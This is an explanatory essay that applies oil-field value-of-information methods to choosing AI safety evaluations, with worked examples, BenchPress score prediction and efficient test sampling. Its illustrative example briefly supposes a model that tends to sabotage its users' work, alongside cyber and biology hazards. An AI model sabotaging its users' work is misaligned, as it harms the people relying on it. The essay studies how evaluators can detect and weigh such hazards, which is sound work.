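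An analyst can draw the whole decision tree for two tests, but the tree grows quickly as tests are added. In *Dynamic Decision Making for Graphical Models Applied to Oil Exploration*, Martinelli, Eidsvik and Hauge (2011) consider drilling sites that could each contain oil, contain gas or be dry. They put the number of scenarios at about 10,000 for six sites and 10¹⁵ for 25. They compare the problem to chess, where a program searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the rest.

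Eidsvik and colleagues describe three shortcuts. In the fixed-order method, planners rank all the tests once, by each test's standalone value minus its price. After each result, they decide only whether to run the next test on the list. This is quick, but the top two tests may reveal nearly the same thing. The expanding method avoids this by building the list one test at a time, always adding the test that contributes most when combined with those already listed. Planners still fix the order before seeing any results. In the one-step-ahead method, they compare all the remaining tests again after every result and run the best one, as if it were the last. This takes the most computing of the three.

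All three would find the best plan in the carbon-storage example, since site 2 is also the best single test. But they can fail when two tests are useful only together. Suppose a project earns 30 if two separate blocks both hold oil and loses 40 otherwise, and each block has an independent 50% chance of holding oil. A perfect test of one block is worth nothing by itself, because the project would still lose 5 on average if that test found oil, so planners who look only one test ahead would never start. But if each test costs 2, testing one block, and then the other only if the first holds oil, gains 4.5 on average. An AI evaluator who values tests one at a time could make the same mistake about a threat that requires two abilities.

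Another way to save computing is to rank wells by how much uncertainty they would remove. *A stochastic approach for optimal sequencing of appraisal wells* (2017) combines this ranking with a value-of-information calculation to justify the wells, and applies the method to data from the Stratton gas field. According to *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026), Scheidt and colleagues proposed ranking mineral drillholes by how much they would reduce uncertainty about quantities such as grade and tonnage.

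The ranking takes less work because nobody has to make a new plan for every possible result. But the contact well in the last section, which would have resolved a large uncertainty without changing any decision, could rank near the top. Calculating the value of information afterwards would catch that mistake, but it would not recover a valuable well that had ranked too low for anyone to consider.

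### Wells that both earn and inform

Some wells produce income as well as information, which makes the order of drilling harder to choose. Brown and Smith (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, studied 25 drilling targets in the North Sea. In their model, a company with one rig chooses another target or quits after each well. They treated this as a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses which slot machine to play next while still learning how well each one pays.

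Gittins and Jones published a neat solution in 1974 for the case where the machines are independent. The gambler calculates an index for each machine and always plays the machine with the highest index. The index is the payment that would leave the gambler indifferent between quitting and continuing with that machine. It reflects both what the machine is likely to pay now and what the gambler might learn from playing it.

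Neighbouring oil targets may have filled from the same source rock, so their results are not independent. Brown and Smith therefore grouped the targets into clusters, modelled the links within each cluster fully, and calculated the indices as if the clusters were unrelated. To estimate how much value this simplification lost, they also calculated what the company could earn if, while working on one cluster, it already knew the results from all the others. No real drilling policy could earn more than that. Their policy came within 0.4% of the best possible, or within 1.0% when they added uncertainty about whether the source rock had produced oil, gas or nothing.

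One of the targets, 9A, would lose money on average if the company drilled it for its own sake. But it is fairly cheap to drill and reveals a lot about its neighbours, so it can be the best place to start in its cluster. If the company could earn a lot by quitting, though, it would probably quit before it could use what it learned at 9A. It would then do better to start with 5C, which has a higher expected value but reveals less.

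Brown and Smith also tried a method that looks one step ahead. In the case without uncertainty about the source rock, it did worse than drilling the target with the highest expected value at each stage. The one-step method assumes the company can learn only from the next well, so it puts too much weight on learning immediately. It started with an informative but unattractive target that Brown and Smith had already ruled out as the best first choice. This problem should be less common with appraisal wells and AI evaluations because they earn little or nothing themselves, so a planner seldom has to give up income to learn.

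### What planning in sequence can gain

Morosov and Bratvold (2021), in *Appraisal campaign selection based on the maximum value of sequential information*, applied sequential testing to appraisal wells. Their method chooses wells one at a time, according to how much the geological data would add to the development plan's value. In a synthetic field with eight candidate wells, it raised the project's expected value by up to 65%. They also mapped how the best campaign changes with the cost of information and with the discount factor, which sets how much less the company values money that arrives later.

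Eight wells are manageable: if each could be undrilled or have one of two results, there would be 6,561 combinations to consider. The 65% is the best case in an invented field, so it shows what a well-chosen campaign could achieve, not what companies should expect. It is far above the roughly 2% that Barros and colleagues found for production data, probably partly because an appraisal campaign comes before the company has committed to a development plan, whereas the production data could only be used to adjust pressures in existing wells.

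Learning brought much less benefit in a more recent model. *A two-stage stochastic programming framework for oil and gas exploration* (Cui, 2026) uses synthetic data to model a company that plans a year of drilling in two rounds, with 30 possible projects in the first and 50 follow-up appraisal projects in the second. A success in the first round raises the estimated chance of success for related follow-up projects, and a failure lowers it.

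With no second round, the portfolios in the study were worth 2.54 billion yuan on average. Adding follow-up projects, without using the first round's results to update their chances of success, raised the average to 3.34 billion. Updating those chances raised it to 3.40 billion, a further gain of only 1.63%. That percentage somewhat understates the value of the first round's results, because even without the updating they determined which follow-up projects the company could choose.

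Still, most of the gain came from having more projects to invest in. When Cui doubled the strength of the link between the two rounds, the gain from updating rose to only about 3%. New information could do little to improve the choice of follow-up projects because those the company chose without updating already had an average success chance of 90%. Updating raised that average to 91%.

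## The case for choosing evaluations by their value to a decision

To choose tests the way an oil company can choose appraisal wells, an evaluator would list the decisions a developer faces, work out which test results would change them, and buy the set of tests that most improves those decisions within the budget. The evaluator would not fund a test whose result would change no decision, even if the test's subject were alarming.

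The method's main attraction is that it makes very different tests comparable. A hacking benchmark gives a success rate, while an uplift trial in biology gives a difference between two groups of people, and there is no sensible way to convert one into the other. But both can prevent mistakes, so the developer can compare the average loss each would prevent. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes mistakes in both directions: an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky release, while one that is too strict can needlessly restrict a useful model and make people trust later warnings less.

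### From field plan to release plan

An evaluation corresponds to the appraisal well, and a plan for releasing the model corresponds to the plan for developing the field. The release plan covers who gets access, when, and with which safeguards. The other parts of the method have counterparts too.

| Appraising an oil field | Evaluating an AI system |
|---|---|
| Appraisal well | Evaluation |
| Realisation of the reservoir | Possible system, one combination of abilities, tendencies and safeguard strength that fits the results so far |
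| Ensemble of realisations | Set of possible systems, each with a probability |
| Development plan | Release plan |
| Earnings from the field, minus the cost of developing it | Benefits of release, minus harm and the cost of safeguards |
| Cost of the well, including delay | Cost of the evaluation, including testers' time and delay |

Nobody appears to have published such a calculation, but some evaluators recommend starting from the decision. Gekker and colleagues, who worked at Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations, advise specifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it. The evaluator then describes the threat, identifies the abilities that would help an attacker most, and sets the level at which each becomes dangerous.

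Gekker and colleagues illustrate this with an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of a model that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluator can leave them out. The official is also worried about insiders, who already know the target, so the evaluator can skip testing outside reconnaissance and focus on movement from one computer to another inside a network. One possible danger level is moving between computers undetected by standard security software.

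Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on these levels while designing the evaluation, so that experts do not argue about them after seeing the results. However, their advice comes from practitioners' experience, and they did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

The list of decisions should be long. As with Burdett and Haskett's eastern well, considering only whether to go ahead would miss some of the value, such as the value of a test that could change a model's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that its risk assessments also inform whether to continue training a model, and that it would use the findings to plan the release of later models.

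### Evaluations that changed a release

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models. For example, Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026, after a 24-hour review. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. The company's formal safety policy did not require this restriction, so an evaluator who had considered only the decisions in that policy would have undervalued the hacking tests.

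OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about a model called Astra. After several days of internal testing, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and increased security. It also planned more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay seems to have been short, since Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6 Astra in September.

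It is harder to tell how much the tests mattered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company added stricter safeguards, including filters to block information useful for making biological weapons and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, so the company could not rule out needing these safeguards. But Anthropic had already decided to add them to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary, so the results mainly justified that decision. Further testing could still have been valuable, because Anthropic was continuing to evaluate Opus 4 and might have returned to the weaker safeguards if they proved sufficient.

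Developers are more likely to announce an alarm than a clean result, but a clean result can be worth just as much if it lets a developer skip an expensive safeguard. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often evaluations affect releases. Even when an alarm changes a decision, the new decision may not be better, because the alarm may have been false.

The Mythos Preview system card comes close to describing a test with little value. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied strong filters anyway. According to the card, once adequate safeguards are in place, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is "less load-bearing" for the overall assessment. If so, the developer should spend less on settling that question and more on testing the filters,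 or on testing whether the model could help experts create new weapons. Anthropic judged that the model could not yet do the latter to a dangerous degree.

### Four tests and a limited budget

The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how the calculation would work. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might be good at hacking, be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, or tend to sabotage its users' work, or any combination of these. For each hazard, the developer can add a safeguard that costs 2 and prevents all loss from that hazard. Each hazard is present or absent independently of the others, so there are eight possible systems, ranging from one with no hazards (a 44% chance) to one with all three (just under 1%).

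| Test | Chance of hazard | Loss | Sensitivity | Specificity | Price | Value before price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Biology test | 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Biology uplift trial | 0.3 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.966 |
| Sabotage test | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The developer should add a safeguard whenever the expected loss without it is more than 2. This is the case when the chance of the hazard is above 20% for cyber and sabotage, or above 2% for biology, where the loss is ten times as large.

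For the cyber test, the chance of the hazard is 30%, so without a test the developer would add the safeguard. Of 100 such models, 30 would be dangerous and 70 harmless. The test would clear 56 of the harmless models and miss 3 of the dangerous ones. After a clean result, the chance of the hazard is therefore 3 in 59, or about 5%, and the developer can drop the safeguard. Across the 100 models, this saves 59 safeguards at 2 each, or 118, and causes 3 losses of 10 each, or 30. The net saving is 88, or 0.88 per model.

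The biology test has the same accuracy and also leaves a 5% chance after a clean result. But 5% is well above 2%, so the developer would still want the safeguard. Dropping it would save 118 across the 100 models and cost 300. The developer would therefore add the safeguard whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. This would be true for any loss above about 39, so the developer could reject the test with only a rough estimate of the harm.

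The uplift trial is accurate enough to change the decision. Of 1,000 models, it would clear 630 of the 700 harmless ones and miss only 3 of the 300 dangerous ones. After a clean result, the chance of the hazard is just under 0.5%, so the developer can drop the safeguard. Dropping 633 safeguards saves 1,266, and the 3 missed models cause losses of 100 each, so the trial is worth 966 in total, or 0.966 per model.

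For sabotage, by contrast, the chance of the hazard is 10% and the developer would go without the safeguard if there were no test, so the test is useful when it raises an alarm. Of 100 models, it would detect 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and raise false alarms on 18 of the 90 harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of the hazard is one in three, and the developer should add the safeguard. Adding it to these 27 models costs 54 and prevents losses of 90. The net gain is 36, so the test is worth 0.36 for each of the 100 models.

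Ranking tests by value per unit of price can miss the best combination, because the developer has to buy each test whole. Suppose the developer has 0.8 to spend. The cyber test ranks first at 2.2, followed by the sabotage test at 1.8 and the uplift trial at 1.6. A developer following this ranking would buy the cyber and sabotage tests for 0.6 and gain 1.24, but the remaining 0.2 would not be enough for the uplift trial. Buying the uplift trial instead of the cyber test would use the whole budget and gain 1.326. The ranking would give the best answer if the developer could spend the remaining 0.2 on a third of an uplift trial.

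| Budget | Best set of tests | Value before price | Value after price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sabotage | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | Cyber | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | Cyber and sabotage | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | Uplift trial and sabotage | 1.326 | 0.526 |
| 1.0 | Uplift trial and cyber | 1.846 | 0.846 |
| 1.2 | All three | 2.206 | 1.006 |

The uplift trial and sabotage test are the better pair only if the developer has no other use for the remaining 0.2. That is realistic if the budget is testers' time in the last week before a release, which can't be saved for later. If the developer could keep the money, the cyber and sabotage tests would be the better pair, with a gain after price of 0.64 compared with 0.526 (last column). The developer can also use the table to set the budget. Increasing it from 0.8 to 1.0 would add 0.52 to the value of the tests.

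Some people who work on safety would object to the uplift trial because, after a clean result, the developer would drop the biology safeguard and accept a 0.3% chance that the trial had missed a dangerous model. Without the trial, the developer would add the safeguard and run no biological risk. On average, the saving on unnecessary safeguards outweighs the added risk, but a government especially concerned about catastrophes might prefer to keep the safeguard and skip the trial.

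### Why the values of related tests do not add up

In the example, the value of a set of tests is the sum of their individual values, because each test concerns a separate hazard with its own safeguard. This is no longer true when two tests concern the same hazard. It can also be false when the hazards are related, since a model that is good at one dangerous task may well be good at another.

Suppose the developer could buy two different cyber tests, each as accurate as the one above, with independent errors. Each is worth 0.88 alone, but together they are worth only 0.888. The second test changes the decision only when it comes back clean after the first raises an alarm. The chance of the hazard is then about 19%, just below the 20% break-even point, so the developer gains almost nothing by dropping the safeguard.

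Two biology tests of the cheaper kind are each worth nothing alone, but the pair is worth 0.602 if their errors are independent, because two clean results would lower the chance of the hazard to about 0.7%, which is low enough to drop the safeguard. The pair costs 0.8, so it would still not be worth buying in this case. It would be worth less if the two tests had the same blind spots, and nothing if they always gave the same result.

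Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a general definition of what a second piece of information adds. In their notation, v(H) is the value of what a person already knows, and v(A, H) is the value of knowing that together with an AI system's advice, A. The advice then adds:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Amin and colleagues prove that this can be any multiple of what the advice would be worth alone, from zero upwards. In one of their examples, about a very rare disease, neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI system's can make the diagnosis probable enough to justify treatment, but the two together can. The same formula applies to evaluations if H stands for the results so far and A for the next test.

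An evaluator with a fixed budget B therefore has to value whole sets of tests, and solve:

maximise V(S), subject to Σ price ≤ B

Here S is a set of tests, and V(S) is the value of information from all of them together. With 20 candidate tests, there are more than a million possible sets. If V(S) is the sum of the values of the individual tests, choosing the best set is a knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack within a weight limit), which standard software solves quickly. Otherwise, the evaluator has to value each set separately or use a shortcut like those for drilling campaigns.

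### The nearest published calculations

The closest calculations concern business decisions about AI rather than the safety of new models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, consider a company that has to assign a language model to each kind of work within a spending limit. The company knows the prices but not how well each model does each kind of work. Its records can be misleading for two reasons. A cheap model may have received easier requests, and the recorded score may be only a proxy for what the company wants, such as clicks used to measure customer satisfaction. Testing models on randomly chosen requests corrects the first problem but not the second.

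Khosravi and Huo first find the best assignment according to the current estimates. They then lower the estimated quality of the chosen models, raise that of all the others as far as the evidence allows, and solve the problem again. If the original assignment is still the best, they call the decision settled, and the company can stop testing. Otherwise, the company gathers more evidence to separate the current assignment from its closest competitor. Similarly, Burdett and Haskett rejected the oil-water contact well because their plan was the best one at either depth.

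On one large benchmark, assigning requests to models using the company's records gave an average quality of 0.4798. Correcting for which requests each model had received raised this to 0.4924, and knowing every model's true quality on every kind of work would have raised it to 0.5255. Better information could therefore raise quality by up to about 0.046, though the better assignments also cost $4,386 per million requests to run, compared with $3,109. Khosravi and Huo also measured the gain in money for 150 paid software tasks. Choosing models with the available quality estimates earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model, and knowing the result of every task in advance would have earned a further $35,000. Like the value of perfect information, the $35,000 is an upper limit, and it is a loose one because no realistic evaluation could predict the result of every task.

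When Khosravi and Huo allowed for as much scoring error as they had measured in real data from a video app, only 1 of 210 cases passed their check for whether the decision was settled. Further testing may not have been worthwhile in the other 209, because a case fails the check if any possibility would change the choice, even one that is very unlikely or would gain the company almost nothing. The value of information takes both the probability and the gain into account.

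Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, uses invented inputs to calculate the value of information directly and decide which trial projects a company should fund. The company can immediately reject a $200,000 trial of an AI agent that issues refunds by itself, because even a perfect trial would provide information worth at most $88,629. Another trial, of an agent that issues refunds after a person approves them, costs $140,000 and appears to be worth $335,104, the most of any on the list. But that value assumes the company could act on the results, and its risk rules would forbid the planned expansion whatever the trial found. Srivastava therefore recommends redesigning the project before reconsidering the trial.

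Srivastava also values a test of a safeguard, which is closer to an AI safety evaluation. Testers plant unsafe actions and count how many the safeguard stops. In the invented case, knowing the safeguard's true success rate would be worth $1,139,964 to the company, and a test with 59 planted actions would be worth $364,648, about a third as much. If the safeguard stopped all 59, the company could be 95% confident that it stops at least 95% of such actions.

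A developer may also need much less testing to choose an option than to measure every option accurately. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used past results to simulate choosing a software agent with separate budgets for testing and for use. The best method tested all the agents a little, dropped the lower-scoring half, and tested the rest more, repeating this until few remained. On a benchmark of software repairs, it reached the target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task.

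That target was lenient, however, because Srinivasan and Menzies accepted any affordable agent whose accuracy they could not statistically distinguish from the best affordable one's, and they required this only 80% of the time on average. With 48 tasks, they could not distinguish an agent that cost $34.16 to run from the leader, which cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 percentage points higher. The saving was also smaller when the evaluator did not know the cost of each task beforehand or had to find the single best agent.

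Looking for the most serious failures is related to choosing by decision value, but it can lead to different tests. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) scored 70 airline customer-service tasks by how much a failure would matter, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method used this score and the estimated chance of failure to choose each next task. With 50 trials, the total of failures it found, weighted by seriousness, was 86% of the maximum possible, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly.

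Maji and Ghose Chowdhury counted every failed trial, so a task's tenth failure counted as much as its first. A developer deciding whether to let an agent handle payments may need only a few failures to decide against it. After that, the developer would learn more from a task whose result could still change the decision.

### Desk research before expensive tests

An evaluator can often learn something useful before running any test. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues advise the UK government to begin with the scientific literature and expert opinion. These specialised AI tools, such as those that design proteins, vary so much that a test for one may be useless for another. The government also cannot easily identify the riskiest tools by their developer or the computing power used to train them, because many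 organisations make them and some advanced tools need relatively little computing power.

Desk research is cheap enough to cover many kinds of tool. If it identifies a high-risk group of tools but not enough information for a decision, experts can probe those tools by hand, and their findings can guide the design of automated tests. Smith and colleagues add that an evaluation can itself be dangerous, since a test that includes a step in making a weapon may teach someone how to do it. They think the extra cost and risk of testing are unlikely to be justified if the literature already provides enough information to decide.

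In the illustrative example, desk research could change which biology test to buy. If it lowered the estimated chance of the hazard from 30% to 10%, the cheaper test would be worth 0.46, slightly more than its price of 0.4, because a clean result would now be enough to drop the safeguard. If it raised the estimate to 60%, the uplift trial would be worth 0.13, far below its price of 0.6, and the developer should add the safeguard without running the trial.

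A quick calculation can also rule out some tests without a full analysis. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker suggests rejecting any test that costs more than half the value of perfect information, since real tests are far from perfect, though he admits he cannot document this rule. In the example, perfect information is worth 1.4 for cyber, 1.4 for biology and 0.8 for sabotage, so all four tests pass. These include the biology test that turned out to be worthless, so a test that passes still needs the full calculation.

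Smith and colleagues call evaluations of general-purpose frontier models an important part of the UK government's work, and they do not recommend replacing them with desk research. A new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, which the published literature cannot reveal. Desk research can still help an evaluator decide what to test, for example by identifying which steps in an attack are hardest for people without AI.

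## The case for running a few evaluations and predicting the rest

Developers now often publish scores on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and the scores tend to rise and fall together. A model that is good at competition mathematics, for example, is usually good at fixing software too. If the scores are correlated strongly enough, an evaluator can run a few well-chosen tests and estimate the scores on the rest, much as engineers estimate the rock between wells. The evaluator can then spend the savings on tests whose results are hard to predict.

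### How BenchPress fills in a missing score

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. The two Microsoft researchers collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. They kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The resulting table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) filled.

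BenchPress fills in the empty cells in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score, s, to its logit, log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit a formula to the known scores.
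4. Use the formula to fill in the empty cells, and convert the results back to percentages.

The formula in step 3 is:

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset is how far the model's known scores are above or below the overall average, and the benchmark offset is the same for the benchmark. The last two terms allow for models that do better on some kinds of benchmark than on others. Each model has two hidden numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂. If a model's u₁ is 1.5 and a benchmark's v₁ is 0.4, the first hidden factor raises the prediction by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 standard deviations.

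The program infers these numbers from the known scores. It starts with random values for the benchmarks' numbers and finds the models' numbers that fit the scores best. It then holds the models' numbers fixed, refits the benchmarks' numbers, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because that number gave the lowest error on scores they had hidden. In the completed table, the strongest pattern was general ability, and the second separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. They also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because those parts were small. The part with 13 benchmarks had only six models, and two factors would explain much of the variation among so few models in any case.

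### How close the predictions come

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else. The median error was 4.6 points, whereas always predicting the benchmark's average would have given about 10. For comparison, running the same benchmark with different testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

They also looked for the best benchmarks to run if an evaluator could afford only a few. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever benchmark reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). When they limited the search to cheap benchmarks, they again selected GPQA Diamond and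 MMLU-Pro, along with one coding test and two mathematics tests.

A harder test used 27 models that were new to the program. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the formula only to models released earlier, revealed a few randomly chosen scores for the new model, and predicted the others.

| What BenchPress knew about the model | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Half of its scores | 4.6 |
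| Five chosen benchmarks | 3.93 |
| Five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 |
| New model, one score | 9.20 |
| New model, five scores | 4.83 |
| New model, ten scores | 2.57 |

All but the first of these figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the scores they had revealed as predictions with no error. This matters most in the last row. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so revealing ten meant that almost half its predictions were counted as having no error. Its median error was 0.5, compared with 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores. The two sets of five benchmarks have another advantage, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error.

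The basic result has held up on other data. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.43. On two tables built from other collections of scores, it was about 2.9, while guessing each benchmark's median gave errors of 4.1 and 7.0.

Predictions are good enough for many comparisons between models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. It was worse at finding the top models, identifying 72.4% of those in the top tenth of a typical benchmark.

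Asking a language model to predict the scores can work even better. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.50 points when given the scores of five similar models and the names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names, its error rose to 4.70 points, so its accuracy may have come partly from memorized published results.

### When the predictions fail

With a median error of 4.6 points, half the predictions miss by more, some by far more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore looked for what makes a score hard to predict. Errors were larger when models' scores on a benchmark were widely spread, when few models had been tested on it, and when no other benchmark closely tracked it. Sharing a topic did not seem to matter, since removing every other benchmark in the same category made no clear difference to the error. The table's only general safety suite had the weakest link to any other benchmark.

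Predictions were worse for weaker models, for models with few known scores, and for models unlike any other in the table. They were also worse when the table contained only much older models, which is a problem for safety testing because the most important model to test is often the newest and strongest.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested that situation with methods that predict a full benchmark score from 10% of its questions. The methods learned from the weaker models and then predicted the scores of the top 30%. All but one did worse than averaging the new model's results on a random sample of questions. The exception did poorly in the ordinary case, where the new models resembled the old ones. BenchPress predicts across benchmarks instead of within one, so it might not fail in the same way. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves say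 that another method is better suited to predicting a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone.

The BenchPress paper lists other limits too. The public scores come from tests run under different conditions, so BenchPress predicts the score a developer or leaderboard would probably report, which may differ from the score in a controlled test. Two factors may not be enough for future models, and nobody has tried the method on specialised areas such as robotics. A benchmark with a predictable score can still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails, whether the model has seen the questions before, and how it handles new kinds of data.

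BenchPress can also estimate how reliable each prediction is. It checks whether other prediction methods give similar scores and whether the table contains enough similar models and benchmarks. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. Across all predictions, though, a range had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time.

### Choosing which runs to pay for

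Evaluators can also save money on the tests they do run. They often want to find the best of many candidates, such as model and prompt combinations, and have little reason to test the bad ones thoroughly. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) applies the kind of index that Brown and Smith used for oil targets. The method updates the indices after each batch of questions and stops when a fully tested candidate has the highest index.

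A simple case with illustrative numbers shows how the index works. Suppose candidate A has finished the benchmark and scored 75. Candidate B is equally likely to score 60 or 80, and finding out costs the equivalent of 1 point. B's index is the score, α, at which the evaluator would be indifferent between accepting α and testing B with α as a fallback:

α = ½ × 80 + ½ × α − 1

This gives B an index of 78, which is higher than A's 75, so the evaluator should test B even though its expected score is only 70. If the test cost 4 points, B's index would be 72, and the evaluator should stop and choose A.

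Xie and colleagues tried this on recorded results from four benchmarks, with between 103 and 1,500 candidates each. The method often found a candidate almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule usually ended the search at 1% to 10% of that cost. The stopping point depends on how many points of performance a dollar is worth, a rate Xie and colleagues chose after trying several on the same benchmarks. The method also treats candidates as unrelated, so it doesn't use the overlap that BenchPress relies on.

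Choosing the best candidate differs from judging whether one model is safe. But the result of a capability evaluation depends on the prompt and tools the tester gives the model, so an evaluator could use the index to find the set-up in which the model performs best on a dangerous task, and then test that set-up thoroughly.

Evaluators can also save runs by repeating some tasks more than others. If a model passes a task with probability p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and close to zero for tasks the model nearly always passes or fails. To estimate the average score as precisely as possible, the evaluator should give each task a number of runs proportional to the square root of its variance. For example, if a model passes one task 50% of the time and another 98%, the best split of 64 runs is 50 on the first and 14 on the second. The estimated average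 then has 24% less variance than it would with 32 runs on each.

In practice the evaluator does not know the pass rates. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first run every task the same small number of times, then use the results to divide up the remaining runs. A few early runs can mislead, since a model that passes a task three times out of three may still fail it on later runs. Their method therefore combines each task's results with the pattern across all tasks, and gives every task at least one more run.

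Shen and colleagues tested this with six Qwen models on 18 groups of questions, after collecting 1,024 answers from each model to every question. Compared with giving every task the same number of runs, the method reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with a budget of eight runs per task, and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing the true pass rates would have reduced it by about 60%. A 33.6% reduction in variance narrows the margin of error by about 19%, which is a useful but modest improvement.

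The method also takes time, because the computers may sit idle while the last early runs finish. At eight runs per task, running every task a few more times was quicker. At 16 or more runs per task, the method saved time overall.

The best split also depends on the goal. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers and may give a different grade each time. Its method aims to limit the largest error on any one answer, so it always sends the next query to the answer with the highest estimated variance divided by the number of queries already spent on it. It matched the accuracy of the closest practical alternatives with almost half the queries. Under this rule, the 64 runs in the example above would split roughly 59 to 5.

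Neither method accounts for how the score will be used. If a developer will restrict a model that passes a certain hacking task more than half the time, it should put its extra runs into that task, even if the task contributes little to the uncertainty of the average.

### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shorten

Sets of questions with short answers allow the largest reductions in computing. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 for these tests while still ranking models in nearly the same order. One group reduced MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

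One reason agent benchmarks are harder to shorten is that they have fewer tasks to cut. The eight that Ndzomga studied have between 45 and 307 tasks, each of which takes many steps. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks from the same benchmark ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so an agent's result on one task is little help in predicting its result on another. Results also depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so a short version chosen using some scaffolds may not work for others.

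Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, since tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The method does not work for every benchmark. SciCode, which tests scientific programming, had only four tasks in that range.

With the best short versions, the correlation between predicted and true rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, down from 90%. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent, even though the ranking was still good. The ranking may be all a company needs to choose between agents, but a developer with a danger threshold needs accurate scores to tell whether an agent has crossed it.

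Some tests can barely be shortened. In The Well, a benchmark for models that simulate physical systems, evaluating one new model design means training it 80 times, for 12 hours each time. Hugging Face found no general way to shorten tests that involve training a model. Such tests include some that measure whether AI can do AI research, an ability that safety evaluators watch closely.

### Using predictions to make a release decision

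Someone who chooses evaluations by their value to a decision would object that BenchPress counts a point of error on a mathematics contest as heavily as a point of error on a hacking test. A small error near a release threshold could lead to a serious mistake, while an accurately predicted score may not affect any decision. The five chosen benchmarks predict the whole table well, but a developer may care about only a few of its columns.

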